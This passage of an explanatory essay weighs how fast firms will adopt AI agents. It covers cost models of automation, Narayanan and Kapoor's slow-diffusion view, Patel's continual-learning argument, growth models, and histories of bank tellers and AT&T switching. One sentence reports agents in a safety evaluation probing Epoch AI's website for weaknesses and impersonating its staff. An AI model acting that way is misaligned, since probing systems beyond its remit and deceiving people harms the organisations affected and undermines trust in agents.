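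Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, revisited the question in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, firms can also choose a cheaper, less accurate system and leave the rest of the task to a person. To estimate the cost of this option, they measured how accuracy improves with more data, more training and a larger model in 4,000 training runs. In a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is defective, a small system could replace 80% of a worker's time on the task. A medium one, with four times the images, five times the training and twenty times the model size, could replace 91%. With 500 possible answers, the small system could replace 35% and the medium one 75%.

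The last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. Firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. This is lower than the 2024 figure even though firms have more options, but the two studies estimate costs differently, so the drop is not evidence of a trend. Sharing a system within an industry group raises the 10.8% to 96.7%, and sharing it across the whole economy raises it to 99.6%.

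Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms build systems separately. If one system serves the whole economy, firms fully automate the work that accounts for 95.8% of the pay, leaving very little for people and machines to share.

This matters for agents because firms already share models that are expensive to build. A handful of companies train large models and sell access to everyone, so a firm that uses one pays nothing to build it. If model building were the main cost, both studies would imply that nearly all the work within an agent's abilities is worth automating now. The case for slow adoption therefore depends on the work each firm must still do for itself.

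Neither study measures this for language models or agents. Svanberg and colleagues expected the economics to be similar for language models, with some differences. Language models adapt to new settings more easily than vision models, and firms often already have plenty of text, but the researchers thought most firms would still need to train a model on specialized knowledge. Li and colleagues extend their results to language models by analogy, since these models also show diminishing returns to scale.

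The 2024 study gave two reasons why general models were unlikely to replace specialized ones: their progress might slow down, which hasn't happened so far, and they lack private data. In one of the study's cases, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones. No outside developer would have enough pictures of those parts to train a model. Today's agents can often look up such parts in a catalog without any training. This saves the manufacturer the cost of training, but it still needs a complete, up-to-date catalog and a safe way for the agent to use it. My guess is that the cost typically moves from building the model to reorganizing the firm.

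### Changing the firm around the technology

Even when the costs favor automation, a firm can take years to benefit because it has to change how people work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier powerful technologies such as electricity did.

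On this view, AI reaches wide use in four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Diffusion may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not lead to faster diffusion.

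For AI, the essay expands these steps into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan illustrated them with software in a July 2026 conference talk, which the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Models learned to write code, companies turned them into coding agents, and programmers then learned through trial and error how to use the agents well. Adaptation would mean changing the industry itself, perhaps with each team writing its own software and buying much less. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades, as it did when manufacturers rebuilt factories around electric motors, and he thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

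In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a sandwich. Its layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering it, and AI compresses the middle one. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work before agents arrived, so even instant, perfect code would make the engineer only 1.5 times faster. The rest of the work includes finding out what customers need and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it.

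Safety slows things further. Narayanan's team measured agents on accuracy and, separately, on reliability, which covers whether an agent

- gets the same result each time it tries,
- copes with small changes in its surroundings,
- can tell whether it has succeeded, and
- fails in ways that people can undo.

Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

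The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of this cost. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on the $20 task, and so get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. If one always fails on the same recognizable 30% of cases, the firm can give those to a person, let the agent do the rest unchecked, and save an average of $13.30 a task. If the other's failures are unpredictable, the firm has to check all its work and redo 30% of it, and saves an average of $9 a task.

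The $9 is still a saving, so poor reliability need not stop adoption where mistakes do little harm. Reliability matters much more where a single failure can delete a company's records or injure a patient. Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes work. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation add further limits. The pair's 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

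The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with organizations that help firms adopt AI. They said managers tend to underestimate how much a firm's practices will have to change, and described uncertainty about returns as a significant barrier. That uncertainty might keep some firms from ever starting, while firms that budget only for the software would start too readily and then stall.

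Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test by watching AI improve, because it is about what happens after a model exists. They write that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to the thesis, and that a breakthrough should not count against it. Evidence against it would have to come from how AI is used, especially from firms reorganizing within a few years.

### Costs first, gains later

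Reorganization also makes the gains hard to measure. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI becomes valuable only after firms have also invested in new processes, new products and trained staff. Economic statistics record a new machine as an investment, but they mostly miss a redesigned process, because they count the hours spent on the redesign as labor without counting the new process as output.

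Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the first year, ten of them stop making units and work out how to rebuild the business around agents. Output falls to 90 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. By the third year the new process is running and the firm makes 120 units, so measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point. Both figures are misleading, because the first leaves out what the ten workers produced, and part of the later gain is a return on their work, just as a new machine would earn a return. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

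The statistics leave out both new intangible investment, which is an output, and the stock of past intangible investment that the firm is now using, which is an input. Early on, the missing output grows faster than the missing input, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later the missing input matters more, and the figures overstate productivity growth.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors used stock prices to estimate the size of the effect. If investors value a firm's computers at far more than the computers cost, the difference may reflect the unrecorded know-how that makes them useful. After counting the unrecorded investments that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. An obvious weakness of the method is that investors also pay more for firms that are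 fashionable or face little competition.

If the J-curve applies to agents, weak productivity figures may be a hopeful sign that firms are investing in gains that will come later. But the figures would look much the same if agents weren't saving much time. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many hours firms spend redesigning work and retraining people.

The J-curve is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan's account. If adaptation has hardly begun, firms have made little of the hidden investment, so that investment can't explain why measured gains are small so far, and the dip would still be to come. If firms are already well into reorganizing, the gains could arrive within years, and his estimate of decades looks too long.

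### Agents that install themselves

The main objection to this view is that agents are getting good at much of the integration work itself. They can read the documentation for an old database, write the code that connects to it and test the result. In the table above, cutting the cost of integration from $110,000 to $11,000 shortens the small firm's wait from 20 years to two, far more than any improvement in the agent's performance on the task itself would.

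Amdahl's law applies to installing an agent as well as to using one, so how far the installation cost falls depends on how much of the work agents can take over. Suppose $70,000 of the $110,000 pays for programming and $40,000 pays for the time people spend agreeing on who may approve what, correcting years of bad records and training staff. If agents did the programming for free, the small firm would still need 3,636 tasks, or more than seven years, to recover the remaining $40,000.

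Narayanan replies that the remaining barriers are "not things that will be solved in the lab". He lists reliability, integration with existing systems, regulation and tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but have never written down. I find this convincing for regulation but only partly for the others. Reliability is a property of the agent, and AI companies are working on it, though it has improved slowly. Integration is partly programming. Tacit knowledge is harder to judge, because an agent might pick some of it up from emails and past cases, but only if the firm gives it access.

 

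AI companies have also begun to do some of the work themselves. The 2025 guide mentions OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, who work inside customers' businesses and helped the farm-machinery maker John Deere set up personalized advice on applying pesticide. This lowers the cost to the customer, but it also shows that in 2025 a leading AI company still needed skilled people to get its models into use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis would be more likely to fail if AI systems began to improve themselves.

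Rapidly falling integration costs can delay adoption for a while. A firm with 4,000 tasks a year would save $44,000 a year and recover the $110,000 integration cost in two and a half years. If it expects that cost to halve next year, it should wait, because waiting saves it $55,000 and loses it only $44,000. A year later, the next halving would save only $27,500, so it should go ahead. The firm with 100,000 tasks should not wait, because a year's delay would lose it $1.1 million.

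Competition pushes the other way. Svanberg and colleagues thought that automating vision would rarely let one firm take much business from another, because vision tasks are a small part of costs. Agents could do a much larger share of many firms' work, so a rival that uses them well could cut its prices by more. The small firm might then never install an agent itself. If it was willing to share its data, it could send its 500 tasks a year to a company that already handles 100,000 and pay anything under $20 for each.

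## The view that agents will spread fast once they are good enough

Integration costs are high when a firm has to build something around an agent. They would be much lower if the agent could work with the same screens, documents and instructions the firm already gives its staff. People who expect agents to spread fast think better models will make this possible, and that firms will then take on agents about as easily as people.

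### The agent as a new employee

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects truly humanlike agents to spread fast because they would be easier to bring into a firm than people. An agent could read all of a company's messages and shared files within minutes and pick up the skills of the agents already working there. Hiring people is also risky, because an employer can't easily tell a good candidate from a bad one and a bad hire is expensive. An employer could avoid that risk by running more copies of an agent it has already tried out. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks people who expect slow diffusion how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately.

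Firms have practice taking on new workers. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports that American employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, while 5.2 million left or lost their jobs. At that pace, employers hire about 65 million people a year without reorganizing the economy.

Since hires outnumbered departures by only about 0.2 million, nearly all hires in effect replaced people who had left. This partly supports the case for fast adoption, because a firm could give work to agents as people leave, without dismissing anyone. But a person who replaces a departing clerk does the clerk's whole job. If an agent does nine-tenths of it, the manager must find someone for the other tenth, and that person may need new duties, new software permissions and a reason to agree. The hiring figures are therefore a good guide to how fast firms could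 adopt agents only if the agents do whole jobs.

The comparison with immigrants has a similar gap. A surgeon who moves abroad usually can't operate until licensed there. Employers also trust staff with sensitive files partly because anyone who misuses that access can lose their career. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November incident report on three events in October 2026, when agents in an outside safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, but cases like this give a company reason to hesitate before opening all its messages and files to an agent.

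Employers' hiring plans show no sign so far that agents are taking the place of new staff. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, which are among the fields most exposed to AI, led the rise in openings in October. This is weak evidence, since it covers one month and advertised jobs may go unfilled. Total hires fell by 104,000 that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026).

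### Copies and new firms

A firm that wants a hundred more accountants has to find and train a hundred people. Once an agent can do the work, the number of copies depends only on the supply of chips. Li and Bye (2026) estimated that supply for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, through 2027, and used this to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make and how many agents each chip could run at once. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees. Running the most capable models, the new chips could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Running a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could supply the hours of 8 billion.

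These estimates count hours of work but not its quality. They also describe what the hardware could do, and nobody yet knows whether firms will want that much. If only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies' revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Their revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, faster than that of any earlier company of their size, but even at that pace it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye call demand the key uncertainty. Companies building the hardware are betting on very fast adoption, so the building boom isn't evidence that adoption will be fast.

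Some of that demand could come from firms that don't exist yet. When an established firm integrates agents, part of the cost is correcting old records and retraining staff. A new firm has no old records, and it can write its rules and hire its staff with agents in mind. It could then undercut established firms, which would have to reorganize or lose customers.

New firms still take time to grow. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes between five and six years to reach half, and few companies double that many times in a row. A software start-up with customers online might manage it. A new hospital needs a building, licenses and doctors before it can treat anyone, so starting new firms instead of reorganizing old ones would be much slower in medicine.

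### Missing abilities or slow diffusion

Patel thinks firms have not yet taken on agents as readily as new employees because agents still can't do what a new employee does. He calls the usual explanation, that technologies spread slowly, "cope" (a comforting excuse). He argues that knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay AI companies trillions for agents that matched them. He roughly estimates that the companies' revenues in late 2025 were about ten thousand times too small for that.

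Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job, which AI researchers call continual learning. He had already argued this in June 2025 in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any work people do.) He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He concluded that large companies were holding back because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

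One of his examples is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. But her lab prepares its slides in its own way, and it would not be worth training a separate model for each small task like this, whereas a person learns each one as it comes up.

The bakery in the vision study had the same problem, because checking ingredients was too small a task to justify the cost of a custom system. The bakery wouldn't need one if an agent could learn the job from a few days of instruction. Learning on the job would therefore remove much of the integration cost, and Patel attributes some of what Narayanan and Kapoor count as slow adaptation to an ability that agents lack.

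Patel also points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills by themselves at work. One reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it is cheaper than teaching it again in every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific knowledge.

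In a comment on his essay, one reader suggested that agents might not need humanlike learning. They could keep notes and files as they work, and so adapt to a firm without any change to the underlying model. A large group of agents could also find out from customers which skills the agents lacked and build training for those skills. Even if the group needed a thousand times as many examples as a person, it could learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting them. The reader granted that this would fail for skills that nobody can practice in bulk, such as winning a war.

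*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog to the June essay, leaves both explanations open. It predicts that abilities, diffusion or both will grow exponentially, with very uneven results until parts of the economy suddenly catch up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, yet the company still had to do a lot of selling before customers adopted its models.

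The two explanations lead to different predictions. If agents lack abilities, firms that work hard at using today's models should gain little more than firms that don't, and use should jump when a new model adds abilities. If diffusion is slow, firms with access to the same models should differ widely, and use would keep rising for years even if the models stopped improving.

Epoch AI has found some support for the missing-abilities view. In November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. But Epoch AI does research, which is probably harder to hand over to AI than routine office work.

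AI revenue, which Patel himself uses as a yardstick, has grown faster than he expected. He thought AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by about 2030. Li and Bye project that revenue will grow fivefold to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which implies that it is already near $200 billion. Models have evidently become useful to many customers sooner than Patel forecast, whether or not they learn as humans do.

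### What falling prices change

Agents are also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price of DNA sequencing, which also fell very fast, fell only about a quarter as quickly.

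The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The decline slows over time, from about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that level to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A firm that can wait a year for its agent therefore gets a large discount, but one that always wants the best model may not save anything. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year, and reports that the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

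Whether a cheaper model makes a firm adopt agents depends on how much of the total cost is the model's fee. Cheaper models hardly mattered for the earlier $20 task because the fee was only $1. Consider a task that takes a person a full day and costs $320 in wages. If an agent charges $260 and a person spends an hour checking the result, at $40, the total is $300 and the firm saves only $20, too little to matter much. After a 13-fold price cut, the fee is $20 and the firm saves $260. A second 13-fold cut would save only about $18 more, because $40 of the remaining $60 is for checking.

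Falling prices can therefore make long, expensive tasks worth automating quite suddenly, but further price drops matter very little after that. One reader of the Epoch AI article commented that the price of a benchmark score leaves out retries, verification and the person who signs off, and expected the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline came from AI companies selling at a loss. If investors are paying for part of the discount, prices could rise when they stop.

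### Enough computing power for everything essential

The strongest theoretical support for this position comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI already exists and asks what the economy looks like as computing power keeps growing. For each task, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor spent on the task, Q is the computing power devoted to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI here means that α is finite for every task. Some tasks may take enormous computing power, but none is impossible for machines.

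Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if, for output to grow without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Energy production is probably a bottleneck. Live theater probably isn't, since an economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of plays, and there would still be a limit to what people would pay for one more.

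In Restrepo's model, machines take over every bottleneck task as computing power grows, because that is where more computing power adds most to output. They may never take over some of the supplementary work, because the same computing power always adds more to output elsewhere. Every task is a bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's formula when σ is below 1, but in Restrepo's model enough computing power eventually removes each bottleneck. In Fortune (2026), he describes the work still left to people as work that "may not be essential for future growth".

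The model's results for pay are less cheerful. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose 100 workers can each do the work of 10 units of computing power, or 1,000 units in total. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing power, the workers earn half of all income. When computing power reaches 99,000 units, total output is 50 times as large and each worker earns the same as before, but labor's share of income has fallen to 1%.

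This supports the view that residual tasks won't hold the economy back forever. It doesn't support any particular date, because the model assumes agents can already do everything and leaves out the cost of installing them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and call his predictions striking, but those predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant computing power.

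Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that some physical tasks may stay with people. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can be much harder for machines than logic or mathematics. Bara therefore assumes that replacing human work takes far more computing power in physical tasks than in cognitive ones. In his numerical example, cognitive and physical work each account for half of output, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income. If no amount of computing power can do some essential physical task, workers keep that half permanently.

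The dates in this example depend heavily on the assumed growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace lasted, the gap between the two dates would shrink from about 80 years to 17. Better robot designs could also lower α, which Bara holds constant.

Even if Bara is right, his objection is a stronger reason to expect wages to hold up than to expect slow growth. His example uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, so abundant cognitive work can partly make up for scarce physical work. If computing power grew at the rate he assumes, output would still rise by about 10% a year. Growth would slow sharply only if the elasticity were below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume.

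### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept their formula and dispute what they put into it. Coey questions several assumptions:

- New ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, so researchers can't aim at the scarce tasks, where an improvement would be worth most.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up research on AI in particular.
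- The model's parameters come from more than 40 years of data. AI may change them, for example by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work.
- The model has no digital workers whose number grows with investment in AI, which could make up for a human workforce that grows slowly.
- Within a task, machines simply replace people, whereas in practice AI may make a person better at the task.

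The point about research aimed at scarce tasks is probably the most important for agents. In the earlier two-task economy, with 1,000 units of one task and 10 of the other, doubling the plentiful task raises output only from 9.9 to 9.95, while doubling the scarce one raises it to 19.6. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to work on the scarce task.

A defender of the model could answer that inventors have always had this incentive, since they gain most from automating scarce, expensive work, and that the historical rate of automation, a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks a year, already includes their efforts. Digital workers would help only if they could do the scarce tasks. A million more agents that write software would add to what is already plentiful. Coey has no growth forecast of his own and concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

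Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double the figure in Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks Jones's automation rate is wrong. The blogger argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data sources end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Jones expects people to keep some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

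Most of that disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive, rather than about economics. The blog predicts general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and treats the remaining problems as ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's slow scenario implies that such robots will not arrive until the 2040s or later. The blog suggests that putting the earlier date into Jones's model would produce roughly the growth the blog predicts.

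The blog also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This seems wrong, because the remaining weak links would still follow the same formula, and the blog itself expects limits such as energy after 2030. If inputs that account for 5% of output could not grow at all while everything else became unlimited, then at σ = 0.3 output would stop at about 3.6 times its starting level. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that level in about five years. Growth could continue at that rate only if energy supply grew quickly too.

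The newsletter Future Economist, covering a lecture Jones gave in Berkeley, reports him as saying that the technologists were right about how AI would develop over the last few years and that this is a reason to trust them more. He added that they may overlook obstacles to broad deployment, such as the weak links in his model.

### Four disputed questions

The three positions disagree about whether redesigning work removes residual tasks. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, and machines must learn to do each one. If firms can instead rearrange work to eliminate a task, as online forms eliminated much of clerks' typing, agents need to learn less before they can do whole jobs.

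Another question is whether cheap labor slows automation. The break-even rule implies that it should. Restrepo's result complicates this, because workers whose pay has fallen toward the cost of computing power can remain cheaper than machines for longer.

Narayanan expects decades of adaptation before working agents are widely used. A few years might be enough if an agent can join a firm the way a new employee does.

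The last dispute is over what can be learned from the agents firms already use, and each position implies a different pattern. If Patel is right, agents will often fail at the parts of a job that depend on knowing the firm. If costs set the pace, many firms will leave capable agents unused. If weak links set the pace, firms will use agents heavily but gain surprisingly little output.

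## Do leftover tasks stay with people, or does redesign remove them?

In the weak-link models, a task that machines can't do stays with a person until machines can do it. But firms have sometimes changed their service so that no employee has to do the task. Economists have traced what happened to the rest of each job after American banks and AT&T each automated the central task of a very large occupation.

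### Bank tellers, cash machines and phones

American banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of ATMs grew almost sixfold to 352,000, according to Econlife (2015), an economics website.

In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) gives two reasons why ATMs did not eliminate bank tellers' jobs. First, ATMs cut the number of tellers a branch needed in the average urban market from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Second, the tasks that machines couldn't do became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

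Bessen's figures are a better explanation of why teller jobs survived than of why they grew. A bank with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each employs 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it employs 1,859, or 7% fewer. Lower costs may not be the only reason banks opened more branches, since American lawmakers relaxed limits on them in the same period.

Teller jobs eventually declined. The University of Michigan puts their number at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, on its *Tellers* page, counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035, roughly the 1970 level. The two sources may count tellers differently, but that probably doesn't explain a fall of about two-fifths in 15 years.

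Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that replacing workers takes much more than automating their tasks. ATMs automated one of tellers' tasks, but customers still used branches. Mobile banking let customers move money and deposit checks from home, so many stopped visiting. Tellers then lost work that had not been automated, such as talking to a shopkeeper about a loan, because the shopkeeper no longer came in.

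The official explanation partly supports Oks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in teller jobs to online banking and branch closures. But it also expects machines inside branches to reduce the number of tellers each branch needs, as ATMs did in the 1990s. Newer ATMs can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches. Automating tasks can therefore shrink an occupation once firms stop opening new branches to make up for it.

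Customers could give up the branch for their phones partly because ATMs already handled cash, which phones can't dispense. Phone banking has removed a large part of the teller's job, but 339,200 people still worked as tellers 18 years after the first iPhone went on sale.

The tasks left to tellers didn't stop banks from buying ATMs, and the United States had more than 400,000 of the machines by 2015. This may be the most useful fact in this history for understanding AI agents. Those tasks did affect how many people banks employed and how much money banks saved. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI's effect on jobs as still in "an ATM phase". If so, current employment figures are a poor guide to what will happen when firms rebuild their services around agents.

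### Why AT&T took 89 years

Telephone operators used to connect every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last local operators in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. The usual obstacles don't explain the delay. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and tested automatic switching almost continuously from 1907. Operators made up more than half its workforce in the 1920s, when it was the country's largest employer, so it had a lot to gain from automating. It was a monopoly,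 but regulators set its prices to give it a return on its capital, which rewarded buying machines.

Part of the delay was technical. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic switches saved nothing and gave no better service, and they took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy.

The rest of the early delay came from the way AT&T had built its business around operators. The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the billing ticket. Operators helped callers who didn't know a number, and dealt with faulty lines. Telephone numbers were also meant to be spoken to a person. In large cities a number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, and callers couldn't dial a name. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the digits on the dial, so callers could dial the start of the name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, put up new buildings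 in some towns, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a benefit from using the same technology for tasks that interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handling a call involves switching and billing, and costs $1 before any savings. If people do both tasks, the firm saves 15 cents because the tasks fit together, so the call costs 85 cents. If a machine takes over only the switching, the firm saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent benefit, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If machines do both, the firm saves 20 cents plus the 15-cent benefit, and the cost falls to 65 cents. Automating the switching alone would therefore lose money even if the machine were free. The firm has to change both tasks or neither, and changing both is expensive.

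An agent that can read the emails and forms people already use should fit in with their work much better than a mechanical switch did. This is probably the best reason to expect that agents won't take 89 years to spread. But improving the fit will still help somewhat, because a firm may have designed its approvals, records and prices for work done by a person.

Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, the size of the local market largely determined when it did so. A thousand subscribers can make about half a million different connections, and 45,000 can make more than a billion. In big cities, operators had to reach more of the switchboard, learn more exchange names and route calls through more lines, so each call cost more as the network grew. Automatic switching slowed this rise in costs, so it was much more valuable in a city than in a small town. AT&T converted an exchange when its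 market had grown enough, or when better equipment made conversion worthwhile in smaller places. AT&T's managers complained of a shortage of operators, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no link between conversions and local employment rates.

Some small independent companies didn't fit this pattern. They bought Strowger's switch for rural exchanges before AT&T used it anywhere, because it was hard to staff a village switchboard around the clock. For them, the switch's main benefit was service at hours when no operator was working, so they didn't need a large volume of calls to justify buying it.

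Feigenbaum and Gross compared towns of up to 100,000 people before and after they converted to dial service, with other towns as a control. The number of telephone operators fell by nearly half, less than the 70–80% AT&T's engineers had expected. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. They were older on average, which suggests that the remaining work took more experience. Telephone companies also hired more clerks and mechanics, partly to do tasks that operators had done on the side. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study, found that young women who reached working age after the conversion got other jobs at about the usual rate. Women who were already operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or not working.

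### The order of the steps

Dial telephones and phone banking changed which steps existed. A firm can also keep every step and change only their order, so that an agent does several in a row and a person checks the work only at the end.

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, the agent tries again whenever the check fails. The time a person can expect to spend on a chain is

time to prompt the agent and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

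where each q is the probability that the agent gets that step right.

An earlier version of the paper contrasts lecturing with tutoring. As Demirer and colleagues describe it, a lecturer can do most of the preparation in one block, while a tutor keeps switching between preparing material and talking to the student. The numbers from their later four-step example show what difference this makes. Suppose a teacher has to prepare two pieces of material and hold two conversations:

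- Preparing a piece of material takes the teacher 8 minutes. Prompting an agent and checking its attempt takes 6 minutes, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time.
- A conversation takes the teacher 6 minutes. Prompting and checking an agent takes 3.5 minutes, and the agent succeeds only 30% of the time.

If the agent prepares one piece, the teacher can expect to spend 6 ÷ 0.7, or 8.6 minutes, on it, which is longer than it takes by hand. If the agent prepares both pieces in a row, the expected time is 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand.

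| Order of the steps | Cheapest arrangement | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, talk, prepare, talk | The teacher does everything | 28 minutes |
| Prepare, prepare, talk, talk | The agent prepares both pieces | 24.2 minutes |

The lecturer gives the agent half the steps, but the tutor has no use for it. Given these times, the lecturer would start using the agent once it succeeded at 61% of preparation steps, and the tutor would start at 75%. A tutor who could prepare everything before the session would therefore benefit from a weaker agent than other tutors need. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may automate several steps at once after the agent improves slightly.

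A chain can also include a step that the agent does badly. In another of the paper's examples, an agent succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Leaving the middle step to a person would take only 6 minutes, but the first step would then need 25 minutes of human time, whether the person does it or checks the agent's version. Giving each step to whichever needs less human time takes 35.4 minutes in total. Letting the agent do all three and checking only the last takes 15.6 minutes, even though the agent needs about four attempts on average.

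This result assumes that a 4-minute check of the last step is enough for the person to notice a mistake made anywhere in the chain. That is plausible for software that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a report with a wrong figure in it, where the firm would have to restore the check in the middle. The model also leaves out the cost of running the repeated attempts.

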